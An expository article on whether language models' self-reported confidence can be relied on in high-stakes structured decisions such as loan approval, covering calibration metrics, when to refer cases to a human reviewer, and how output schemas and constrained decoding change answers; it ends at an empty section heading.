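# Reliability of language models' self-reported confidence in high-stakes decisions

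## Decision, risk level and confidence: what each field claims and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece, or token, at a time. Institutions that build these models into their software often need answers that another program can read, so they ask for structured output, which is a response in a fixed format with named fields. A schema specifies the fields, their order, their types and their allowed values. When the task is a decision, the schema often includes a confidence field, which the model fills with a number meant to express how likely its answer is to be right. This number is the model's stated confidence, also called verbalised or self-reported confidence. Software can use it to approve a case, decline it or pass it to a person, so its reliability matters wherever a wrong decision has serious consequences.

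A common format is JSON, a plain-text notation of field names and values. A lender that asks a model to assess an application for a personal loan might receive this invented record:

```json
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "risk_level": "medium",
  "confidence": 0.95
}
```

Suppose the lender's schema defines medium risk as a 10% to 30% chance of default but describes confidence only as a number from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.95 is then ambiguous. If it is the chance that the borrower repays, it contradicts a rating of medium risk, which implies at most 0.90. It could also be the chance that approving is the right decision, or the share of times the model would approve if the lender sent the same file repeatedly. A program that compares 0.95 with a cut-off will run without an error whichever quantity the model has supplied.

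### What the 0.95 could mean

The probability of default is the chance that a borrower fails to repay within a set period. It describes the borrower, and it is meaningful only when the period and the event that counts as default are defined. The Bank for International Settlements' bank-capital standards use a one-year probability for each internal grade that a bank gives its corporate, government and bank borrowers. Under the United Kingdom's *Capital Requirements* rules, a borrower defaults when the lender considers full repayment unlikely without steps such as seizing collateral, or when a material payment is more than 90 days late. Regulators may extend the 90 days to 180 for some loans secured on property. A language model's risk level of "medium" doesn't refer to a specific period or event unless the lender's schema defines them.

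Researchers usually define confidence as an estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is correct, and *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) starts from this definition. The meaning of "correct" is clear for a trivia question, but a lender has to choose what it means for a loan decision. The lender could call an approval correct if the borrower repays, if the approval follows the lender's written policy, or if an experienced underwriter would also have approved the loan.

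The confidence a model should report depends on what counts as a correct decision. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of default. If an approval is correct when the borrower repays, the probability that approving is correct is 0.80. If the policy is to approve everyone whose chance of default is below 25%, an approval is correct when the applicant's chance of default is in fact below 25%, and a thorough file might justify 0.95 confidence in that. So a model can be highly confident that an applicant has a substantial risk of default, just as a gambler can be nearly certain that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six.

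Intelligence analysts also have to separate likelihood from confidence. *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), assigns probability ranges to words for likelihood ("likely" means 55–80%) and treats an analyst's confidence separately, basing it on factors such as the quantity and quality of the source material. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A loan schema can likewise have one field for the probability of default and another for the probability that the decision is correct, with each defined in its field description.

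The remaining candidate is consistency, the share of repeated runs in which the model returns the same decision. A model that approves a file in 19 runs out of 20 has a consistency of 0.95. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the credence that an answer is correct from the frequency with which the model generates it, and treats the two as equal only under an explicit assumption. That assumption often fails. For example, a model that mistakes an applicant's annual income for monthly income may do so in every run and wrongly approve the file each time.

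Researchers have measured such errors outside lending. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) classes an error as self-consistent when the model's default answer and 15 further samples all agree in meaning and are all wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of a set of hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed, though the class of graduate students who ran it did not log the model version. Althoubi's own experiment, which had tighter controls, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, kept everything else the same, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincided. They coincided more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 13 percentage points. This measure is hard to apply to loan decisions because the only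 options are "approve" and "decline", so any two wrong decisions on the same file are identical, whereas wrong answers in arithmetic can differ.

### Scoring a batch of decisions

Once the lender has settled what counts as correct, scoring the confidence field is easy. Standard metrics need two entries per case, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out: a confidence $c_i$ and a mark $z_i$, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. The metrics test for two properties. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that of all answers given 80%, 80% are right:

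$$P(Z=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every value } c \text{ that occurs.}$$

Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale.

In a hypothetical example, a model made 100 loan decisions, which the lender later checked. The model gave 80 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 68 of those were right. It gave the other 20 a confidence of 0.70, and 12 were right. Overall accuracy was 80%.

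**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of similar confidence, weighted by group size. With $N$ cases in groups $B_m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In the batch, accuracy is 0.85 where the model stated 0.95 and 0.60 where it stated 0.70, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.85 - 0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.60 - 0.70| = 0.10.$$

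The model is overconfident by ten points in both groups.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2.$$

The 68 right decisions at 0.95 add $0.05^2$ each to the sum of squared errors, and the 12 wrong ones add $0.95^2$ each. At 0.70, the 12 right decisions add $0.30^2$ each and the 8 wrong ones add $0.70^2$ each. The total is $0.17 + 10.83 + 1.08 + 3.92 = 16$, and dividing by the 100 decisions gives a Brier score of 0.16. The 12 wrong decisions at 0.95 account for about two-thirds of that score.

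**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Ties count as half, the convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out, so a score with no information gets 0.5:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(C^{+} = C^{-}),$$

where $C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$ are the confidences of a right and a wrong decision. The batch has 80 right and 20 wrong decisions, hence 1,600 pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in $68 \times 8 = 544$ of them. The two tie in $68 \times 12 + 12 \times 8 = 912$. AUROC is therefore $(544 + 456)/1600 = 0.625$, modestly better than chance.

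If we replace the model's numbers with 0.80 for every case, the average confidence equals the accuracy, so ECE drops to zero. The Brier score is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$, the same as before. AUROC falls to 0.5 because identical scores give no ranking. A third version keeps the model's two groups but uses each group's observed accuracy, 0.85 and 0.60, as its confidence.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
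|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 80 cases, 0.70 for 20 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.625 |
| 0.80 for every case | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 for 80 cases, 0.60 for 20 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.625 |

A model can achieve an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every file. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general form in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every item. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

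The tie between the first two Brier scores has an exact explanation. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) sets out a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. For groups of size $n_k$ with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and overall accuracy $a$,

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

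*Calibration in Context* (2026) uses these three names for the terms. The model's own numbers give $0.01 - 0.01 + 0.16$ and the constant gives $0 - 0 + 0.16$, so both score 0.16. The model's overconfidence added 0.01 to its score, and its ability to sort cases subtracted the same amount. Correcting the overconfidence while keeping the sorting removes the first term and leaves 0.15.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest if and only if the predictions equal the true probabilities (Hoessly, 2025, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). ECE does not have this guarantee. But the Brier score's uncertainty term can make comparisons across portfolios misleading. If 98% of decisions are right, reporting 0.98 confidence every time gives a Brier score of about 0.02, far below any in the table, even though the constant confidence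 gives no information about which decisions are wrong.

Choosing between confidence signals on ECE alone can favor the less useful one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions, not loans. For 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, which the models gave as one of five labels, with agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but agreement had twice the discrimination term, 0.064 against 0.032, and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, so a constant confidence of 0.28 would have had a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by about half as much as agreement did. Its ECE was low because it stayed near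 the models' average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50 after calibration.

ECE is also hard to measure well. The invented batch has only two confidence values, so each value forms its own group. When there are many values, the analyst must sort them into bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. If half the cases in a bin carry 0.92 and are right 98% of the time, while the other half carry 0.98 and are right 92% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, and the bin adds nothing to ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that, for a model whose probabilities can take any value in some interval, no estimator of a squared version of ECE is accurate for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. They propose comparing cases with neighbouring probabilities instead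 of using bins. The problem is smaller for stated confidence, which tends to come in a few round values, because the lender can treat each value as its own group.

Small sample size is a harder problem to avoid. With 12 right out of 20, a rough 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from 39% to 81%, so the lender cannot tell whether the stated 0.70 is wrong. With 68 right out of 80, the interval runs from 77% to 93%, which excludes the stated 0.95. Chance alone also pushes ECE above zero. A perfectly calibrated score with the same two values, on the same number of cases, would have an ECE of about 0.03 on average. If a lender tests two models on a hundred files each, a difference of that size is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

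### Where the practice of asking for a number came from

Asking models to state their confidence became common largely because of a study by Tian and colleagues (2023), which compared methods by expected calibration error (ECE). They tested chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, that had been tuned on human feedback, a training stage that rewards answers people prefer. Some earlier studies had suggested that this tuning left token probabilities, the probabilities a model's output distribution gives to a piece of text, poorly calibrated. Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities on three sets of factual questions, often with half the ECE. Their prompt, as quoted in Kim and Kang's *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". A confidence field in a loan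 schema is much the same request in another format. It needs no access to the model's internals and no second call, which also helped make the method common.

Later comparisons disagreed, and Kim and Kang offer one reason. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Across five open models and four question sets, this reversed which signal had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 settings. The 2023 result is therefore weak support for a confidence field used with a different model, task and prompt. A lender can't look up the model's calibration in the developer's documentation either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The GPT-4 report had included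 some.

### When to automate

The reason for wanting a calibrated number is that it can settle, case by case, whether a person should look at the file. Suppose a wrong automated decision costs $L$, a human review costs $R$, and the reviewer always gets the decision right. If the model's decision is right with probability $p$, automating costs $(1-p)L$ on average and reviewing costs $R$. Automating is cheaper when

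$$(1-p)L < R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{L}.$$

If an error costs £2,000 and a review costs £200, the threshold is 0.90. If a review costs as much as an error, the threshold is zero and review never saves money.

Statisticians call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it as rejecting a case when the highest class probability is at most $1-c$, where $c$ is the cost of rejection if an error costs 1; here $c = R/L$. The rule only requires a score to fall on the correct side of this threshold, which is a weaker requirement than full calibration. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with $c = 0.2$ it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both are past 0.80.

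The model in the invented batch fails at exactly that. Its stated 0.95 clears a threshold of 0.90, but those decisions are right only 85% of the time. The lender would automate 80 cases, pay for 12 errors (£24,000) and review the other 20 (£4,000). Reviewing all 100 would have cost £20,000. At a review cost of £500 the threshold drops to 0.75, and the same overconfident score now sends each group the right way:

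| Confidence reported | Total cost, review at £200 | Total cost, review at £500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 80 cases, 0.70 for 20 | £28,000 | £34,000 |
| 0.80 for every case | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 0.85 for 80 cases, 0.60 for 20 | £20,000 | £34,000 |

The first two rows have the same Brier score, but each costs less than the other at one of the two review costs. Whether overconfidence or an inability to sort cases does more harm depends on where the threshold falls. The version that sorts the cases and reports their observed accuracy is never worse than either. This is the practical reason for recalibration, which uses labelled cases to fit a mapping from raw scores to probabilities that match observed frequencies.

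This threshold assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If a reviewer errs with probability $e$ at the same cost $L$, reviewing costs $R + eL$ and the threshold falls to $1 - e - R/L$. For the £200 review, a 5% error rate lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85.

The other assumption, that every error costs the same, fits lending badly. A lender usually loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to find the decision with the lowest expected loss and refer the case if that loss exceeds the cost of referral. Suppose a default costs £8,000, wrongly declining a borrower costs £1,000 in lost profit and a review costs £200. If $q$ is the probability of default, approving costs $8000q$ on average and declining costs $1000(1-q)$. The lender should approve automatically only when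 $q$ is below 2.5%, decline automatically only when it is above 80%, and review everything in between. The applicant with a 20% chance of default should therefore be referred to a person, even if the model is very confident in that estimate.

An automatic approval needs a 97.5% chance of being right and an automatic decline needs only 80%, so a single cut-off on the confidence field cannot work for both. The lender can check the 97.5% against repayments, but it cannot check the 80% this way because declined applicants have no loan to repay.

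## How a required output format changes a model's answer

A model can reach a different decision on the same file when it has to fill in a record instead of answering in prose, and the thresholds for automating a decision don't account for this. A required format can change the decision in two ways. First, the prompt describes the record, and that description influences what the model writes, as any other instruction would. Second, the decoder, the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, can block every token that would break the required format, a technique called constrained decoding.

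A lender can specify the format only in the prompt and check each record when it arrives, but many records may fail the check. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, gave nine OpenAI and Anthropic models a schema in the prompt only, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts, including retries, failed validation. The most common fault was JSON wrapped in code-block marks. Removing the marks repaired only 48% of those records, because the rest also broke a schema rule, usually a limit on a field's length. Constrained decoding prevents many such failures, but it can't enforce agreement between fields, which JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON records, can't express. A lender therefore needs separate code to catch a record that rates a borrower medium-risk but gives a 0.95 chance of repayment.

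### Constrained decoding step by step

A language model writes from left to right. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and the text so far. Under constrained decoding, the software then does three things:

1. It works out which tokens could continue a valid record and sets the probability of all the others to zero.
2. It divides the surviving probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one again.
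3. It draws the next token from this new distribution, or takes the most probable one.

If $p(v)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ and $A$ is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

$$q(v) = \begin{cases} p(v)/\alpha & \text{if } v \in A,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha = \sum_{u \in A} p(u).$$

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) call $\alpha$ the feasible mass in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. If $\alpha$ is close to one, the model would have followed the schema anyway, whereas a small $\alpha$ means the mask has excluded most of the model's probability mass.

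Suppose a loan file lacks proof of income. The model has reached the decision field, and the schema permits only APPROVE or DENY. In this invented example, each option is a single token:

| Next token | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| ASK_FOR_DOCUMENTS | 0.80 | 0 |
| APPROVE | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| DENY | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Anything else | 0.02 | 0 |

The permitted answers have a total probability of 0.18. The recorded decision will be APPROVE two times out of three, or every time if the decoder always takes the most probable token. The decision field doesn't show that the model put 80% of its probability on asking for documents. A lender that logs token probabilities after the mask is applied would see 67% for APPROVE instead of the original 12%.

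In this example the mask keeps APPROVE twice as likely as DENY, but a mask can also reverse the order of the permitted options, because words often span several tokens and the mask applies only to the next token. Suppose the model's first token is "A" with probability 0.5 and "D" with probability 0.3. After "A", it continues to ASK 80% of the time and to APPROVE 20% of the time. After "D", it always writes DENY. Without a constraint, DENY has a probability of 0.30 and APPROVE only 0.10. A mask that permits only APPROVE and DENY allows both first letters and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. APPROVE is then the only valid continuation after "A", so it also gets the probability that would have gone to ASK, and the model outputs APPROVE 62.5% of the time.

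*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes this kind of masking as myopic and contrasts it with grammar-aligned decoding, which aims to keep the model's own proportions among complete valid outputs. Here that would give DENY 75% of the time. Sampling exactly from that distribution is intractable, so practical methods approximate it. The lender could more simply make ASK a permitted value, which removes the distortion in both examples.

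### What formats cost in accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started the debate over output formats by reporting that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a set format. A reply on the blog of the software company dottxt attributed the drop to differences between the prompts for formatted and free-form answers. An experiment would have to change the prompt and the decoder separately to settle the question.

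Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published) on competition mathematics problems, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters. In these runs, the researchers switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models write before their visible answer. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format (JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX) and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it. The prompt therefore accounts for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Unreadable output explains little of the loss, because the researchers looked for an answer even when the output broke the format.

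Some of the lost accuracy may come from models writing out less of their reasoning when a format is required. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted responses were shorter than the same model's free-form response to the same question. Right answers turned wrong least often when the two responses were about the same length, and most often when their lengths differed greatly in either direction. This is a correlation, but the results of remedies are consistent with the explanation. When a model answered in prose first and converted the answer to the required format in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two.

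Three of the four commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt requested a format. Enforcing a format had less predictable effects. GPT-5.4 nano did about as well with enforced JSON as with free text, but its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points with enforced XML, where it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. A lender can't assume that a model that performs well with one enforced format will perform well with another.

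Reddy and colleagues found a much larger drop in accuracy from the decoder. They tested six older open models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a schema that requires a list of steps and then an answer. The last column below comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, where an answer counted as right only if the JSON was also valid.

| Model | Free form | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced | JSON requested, invalid records count as wrong |
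|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 47.0% |

Requesting JSON lowered scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6. But without enforcement, many of the right answers apparently arrived in broken JSON, which is no use to anyone who needs records that software can read. When those answers are counted as wrong, as in the last column, enforcement does about as well as the prompt alone, from 0.4 points worse to 3.4 points better. Mathematics may be an unusually hard case, since its notation is full of backslashes, which JSON restricts.

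Some of the remaining disagreement between the two studies comes from averaging. In Lee and colleagues' results, enforcement lowered scores by 1.6 points on average overall, but by about 4 points for JSON on mathematics, and by about 11 in the smallest model. The studies also used different models. Reddy and colleagues tested older ones, and the feasible mass was generally lowest in the smallest model.

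Both studies made the model reason inside the format. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) let each model reason in free text, kept that reasoning fixed, and constrained only a second step, in which another model extracted the answer. The task was to join the last letters of four names, and the constraint required exactly four letters. With a JSON answer, enforcing the constraint raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of more than 10 points in one model, but accuracy rose in all six models reported.

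A short proof in the same paper explains why. Let $x$ be the prompt, $R$ the fixed reasoning and $Y^*$ the right answer, and let $Z_t$ be the feasible mass at step $t$ along the way to $Y^*$. If the schema permits $Y^*$, its probability under the constraint is

$$P_C(Y^* \mid x, R) = \frac{P(Y^* \mid x, R)}{\prod_t Z_t} \;\ge\; P(Y^* \mid x, R),$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than one. In the loan example, if APPROVE is right, the constraint raises its probability from 12% to 67%. If the right response is to ask for documents, the constraint lowers the probability of a right response from 80% to zero, and the proof doesn't apply. Nor does it cover a constraint that changes the reasoning itself, which is what can happen when the model has to reason inside the record.

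So the three results are compatible. Enforcing a format on a short answer, after the model has finished reasoning, does little harm and may help if the schema includes the right answer. Enforcing it on the reasoning can do more harm, at least in small models. Researchers have also compared JSON with free text on loan decisions, which none of these tasks involve.

Converting an answer to a required format can introduce errors even when the model reasons freely first. Reddy and colleagues had models write an unconstrained draft and then, with the draft in view, produce the record under constraint. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, still well short of the 76.0% it reached in free form. In the four models for which they give a breakdown, 16% to 27% of right drafts became wrong final answers. A lender that converts free-text assessments into records should therefore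 check a sample of the records against the text.

### Why field order matters

The left-to-right rule also applies within a record. If the schema puts the decision $d$ before the reason $r$, the model's probability for the pair is

$$P(d, r \mid x) = P(d \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, d).$$

When the format puts the decision $d$ before the reason $r$, the decision depends only on the prompt $x$, and the reason can only justify it afterwards. If the reason comes first, the joint probability is $P(r \mid x)\,P(d \mid x, r)$, so the decision can depend on the reason. Likewise, a confidence number that follows the decision describes a choice the model has already written down.

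Reddy and colleagues give a small example in which a model had to solve $3(2x-1)=81$ using a schema with a single answer field and no room for working. Constrained to this schema, the model wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step. With a free-text draft in its context, it wrote 14, the correct answer.

Adding a reasoning field before the answer can make a model much more accurate. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) asked models to sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories with made-up names, whose definitions appeared only in the schema. Requiring a reasoning field before the category raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five model configurations that had room to improve. The comparison schema had no reasoning field, so these gains show the effect of adding one, not of changing the order of the two fields.

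*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested the order of explanation and answer more directly. Darmok is a system that solves the London *Times* cryptic crosswords, and its prompt specifies a JSON record with an explanation of each clue followed by the answer. Chatterjee put the answer first, also removed a field for a draft answer, and tested two models on 463 clues. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.2 points with Claude Fable 5, but neither change was distinguishable from the variation between repeated runs.

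This is consistent with the left-to-right argument, because both models write hidden reasoning before the record and can draw on it wherever the answer field appears. But a visible reasoning field can still help. In Lin's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 17.5 points from the extra field even with its own reasoning set to medium. Putting the reason before the decision is therefore the safer order for a loan record.

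A requested field can affect the answer even if it comes after the answer in the output, because the model reads the whole request before it starts. When Chatterjee removed the solving guidance and asked only for an answer and a confidence score, with no explanation, Gemini ran out of time on 15% of clues instead of 25%, but the share of its answers that were right fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Part of that fall could come from harder clues that it had left unanswered under the longer prompt. On the clues that it answered under both prompts, the shorter prompt still lost nine acceptable answers, meaning right answers with enough stated confidence for Darmok to use, and gained none. According to Chatterjee, having to justify an answer kept the model searching when it would otherwise have guessed.

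### Field names and descriptions as instructions

A field's name is part of the text the model continues when it writes the value, so the name's wording can steer the value even when the decoder supplied the name. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, measured this on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Le kept the prompt the same and changed only the name of the reasoning field in the enforced schema, from "steps" to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning.

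In one study, renaming a field in the required output format raised accuracy in five models and lowered it in two. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. One model gained 6.4 points when the decoder always picked the most probable token but lost 13.4 when it sampled at random. On MATH500, most of the effects were too uncertain to tell whether accuracy had risen or fallen. The models were small, and the study doesn't identify wording that works everywhere, but it does show that renaming a field can change a system's results even when the prompt and data stay the same.

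Schemas can also include a written description of each field, and a lender would naturally define "medium risk" or "confidence" there. Lin tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, placing the same definitions either in the schema or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did 11 to 13 points worse with the definitions in the schema. In the other eight configurations, the difference was less than two points.

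In a second test, the system prompt gave the right definitions, but the schema's field descriptions matched them to the wrong categories. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly following the schema. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 5 to 7 points. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 barely changed.

The mislabelled definitions were an extreme case, and the test used only 48 messages. Still, a milder conflict could easily arise in lending. A team might narrow "medium risk" in the prompt from a 10–30% chance of default to 10–20% and leave the old range in the schema. Every record would still pass validation, but whether it used the new range or the old one would depend on the model. Lin recommends keeping one master copy of each definition and generating the other text from it.

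### Whether asking for confidence changes the decision

If names, descriptions and requests for explanations can all affect an answer, a confidence field might too. A model that has to rate its own certainty could give a more cautious answer, or a different one. The lender would then be measuring confidence in a decision that the confidence field had changed.

Chatterjee tested this on the same 463 crossword clues and the same two models. One arm used Darmok's full prompt, which has fields for a confidence score and a reason for it. Another kept the explanation of the clue but dropped the confidence fields, and in a third the model was asked only for the answer. In the full prompt, the confidence fields come between a draft answer and the final one, so the model could change its answer.

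Requiring confidence fields almost never changed a model's answer. Gemini gave the same answer with and without the fields on 317 of the 322 clues it completed both ways (98.4%), compared with 99.7% agreement between two runs of an identical prompt. Claude gave the same answer on 350 of 365 (95.9%), compared with 96.7% for identical prompts. On these clues, removing the fields left Gemini's accuracy unchanged and lowered Claude's by 0.5 points. Across all 463 clues, counting unfinished ones as wrong, accuracy was 1.9 points higher without the fields for Gemini and 1.3 points higher for Claude, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The runs without confidence fields also lacked the draft answer, but comparing them with an earlier run that had confidence fields and no draft gave nearly the same agreement, 98.7% for Gemini and 96.8% for Claude.

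This is good evidence about crosswords but weaker evidence about loan decisions. A cryptic clue has one right answer, and the wordplay lets the solver confirm it. A borderline loan application offers no such check, and if a model assigns approval and refusal nearly equal probability, a slight change in the prompt could change the decision. The position of the confidence field also matters, because a number written after the decision can't influence it, although the prompt's request for that number still could.

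A lender can run the same experiment on its own past applications by sending each file twice with the confidence field and once without it. It would then compare how often the decision changes when the field is removed with how often it changes when the same request is repeated. It would help to count borderline files separately, since their decisions could change often even if the overall rate is low.

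## Structured outputs in loan approval and other rule-based decisions

A hardship story can sway a loan officer even when the lender's rules exclude it. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether such emotional stories also sway a model whose prompt states the rules, and compared JSON with free text on loan decisions as part of the study.

### Explicit rules and emotional stories

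Chun and Elkins wrote nine scenarios, three each in lending, emergency triage and university grade appeals. The lending prompt allowed approval only if the applicant had a credit score of at least 680, debt payments of at most 40% of income, and a stated income within 5% of the documented figure. A fourth rule excluded hardship stories from consideration. One applicant had a credit score of 672, so the right decision was to deny the loan. The models received this file with an emotional plea, with a neutral passage of similar length, or with the score raised to 700, which was the only change that should have altered the decision.

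Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, gave 16,564 valid responses. The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with emotional stories than with neutral passages (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4). When a decisive fact changed, the models gave the right new decision in 82% of checks, and in at least 97% of the financial and medical ones, so they weren't simply repeating one answer. A one-line instruction to approve regardless raised the approval rate from 34% to 85%, although it barely affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Chun and Elkins estimate that framing effects in people are about 100 times larger, but that figure comes from other experiments, which didn't test people on these nine scenarios.

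Follow-up experiments varied the format. The shift in this table is the approval rate with emotional stories minus the rate with neutral passages, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of responses that failed the protocol. Chun and Elkins attribute these failures mainly to formatting problems.

| What varied | Version | Shift (95% interval) | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | JSON | −0.5 (−4.0 to +2.9) | 6.0% |
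| | Free text | −0.8 (−4.2 to +2.8) | 0.0% |
| Output fields | Four | −0.9 (−4.5 to +2.6) | 5.6% |
| | Two | −0.1 (−3.5 to +3.3) | 2.1% |
| Place of the story in the prompt | Separate block | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.6) | 5.5% |
| | Inside the applicant's JSON data | +1.1 (−2.5 to +4.8) | 7.8% |

The JSON and free-text shifts are practically the same. The difference in failures is harder to interpret, because free text has no required format to break. Chun and Elkins extracted the free-text decisions by pattern matching, and for about a fifth of the responses they used the first match. The first match could be wrong when a response discusses approval before settling on denial.

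The last two rows concern the input format, which is a separate choice from the output format. For example, a lender can supply applicant data as JSON and ask for prose. Moving the story into the applicant's data had no clear effect on decisions here. The largest shift, which came when Chun and Elkins also removed the rules against using such stories, was 2.4 points, with an interval that included zero.

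None of these tests shows whether JSON makes loan decisions more or less accurate. If a model approved 30% of files in JSON and 40% in free text regardless of the story, its approval rate would not shift between stories in either format, but the format would still change the decision on at least a tenth of the files. The accuracy losses that other researchers found on mathematics problems could therefore also occur in lending without appearing in this table.

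The scenarios also leave little room for judgement. Chun and Elkins added a borderline loan with a credit score of exactly 680 and debt payments at 39.8% of income, but it still met every rule, and the models approved it every time. A borderline grade appeal required more judgement, because the models had to decide whether a 40% complete assignment showed "substantial progress". The emotional story raised approvals of that appeal by 8.2 points, but the interval ran from −1.5 to +17.9, so this is only weak evidence that stories matter more when a rule is vague. Much of the rise came from Llama-3-8B, which shifted by 50 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which shifted by 37.

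The schema had no confidence field, so the study can't show whether a story lowers a model's confidence when the decision stays the same. Chun and Elkins used response length as a rough proxy for confidence and found almost no difference (164 versus 161 tokens).

### What stated reasons reveal and hide

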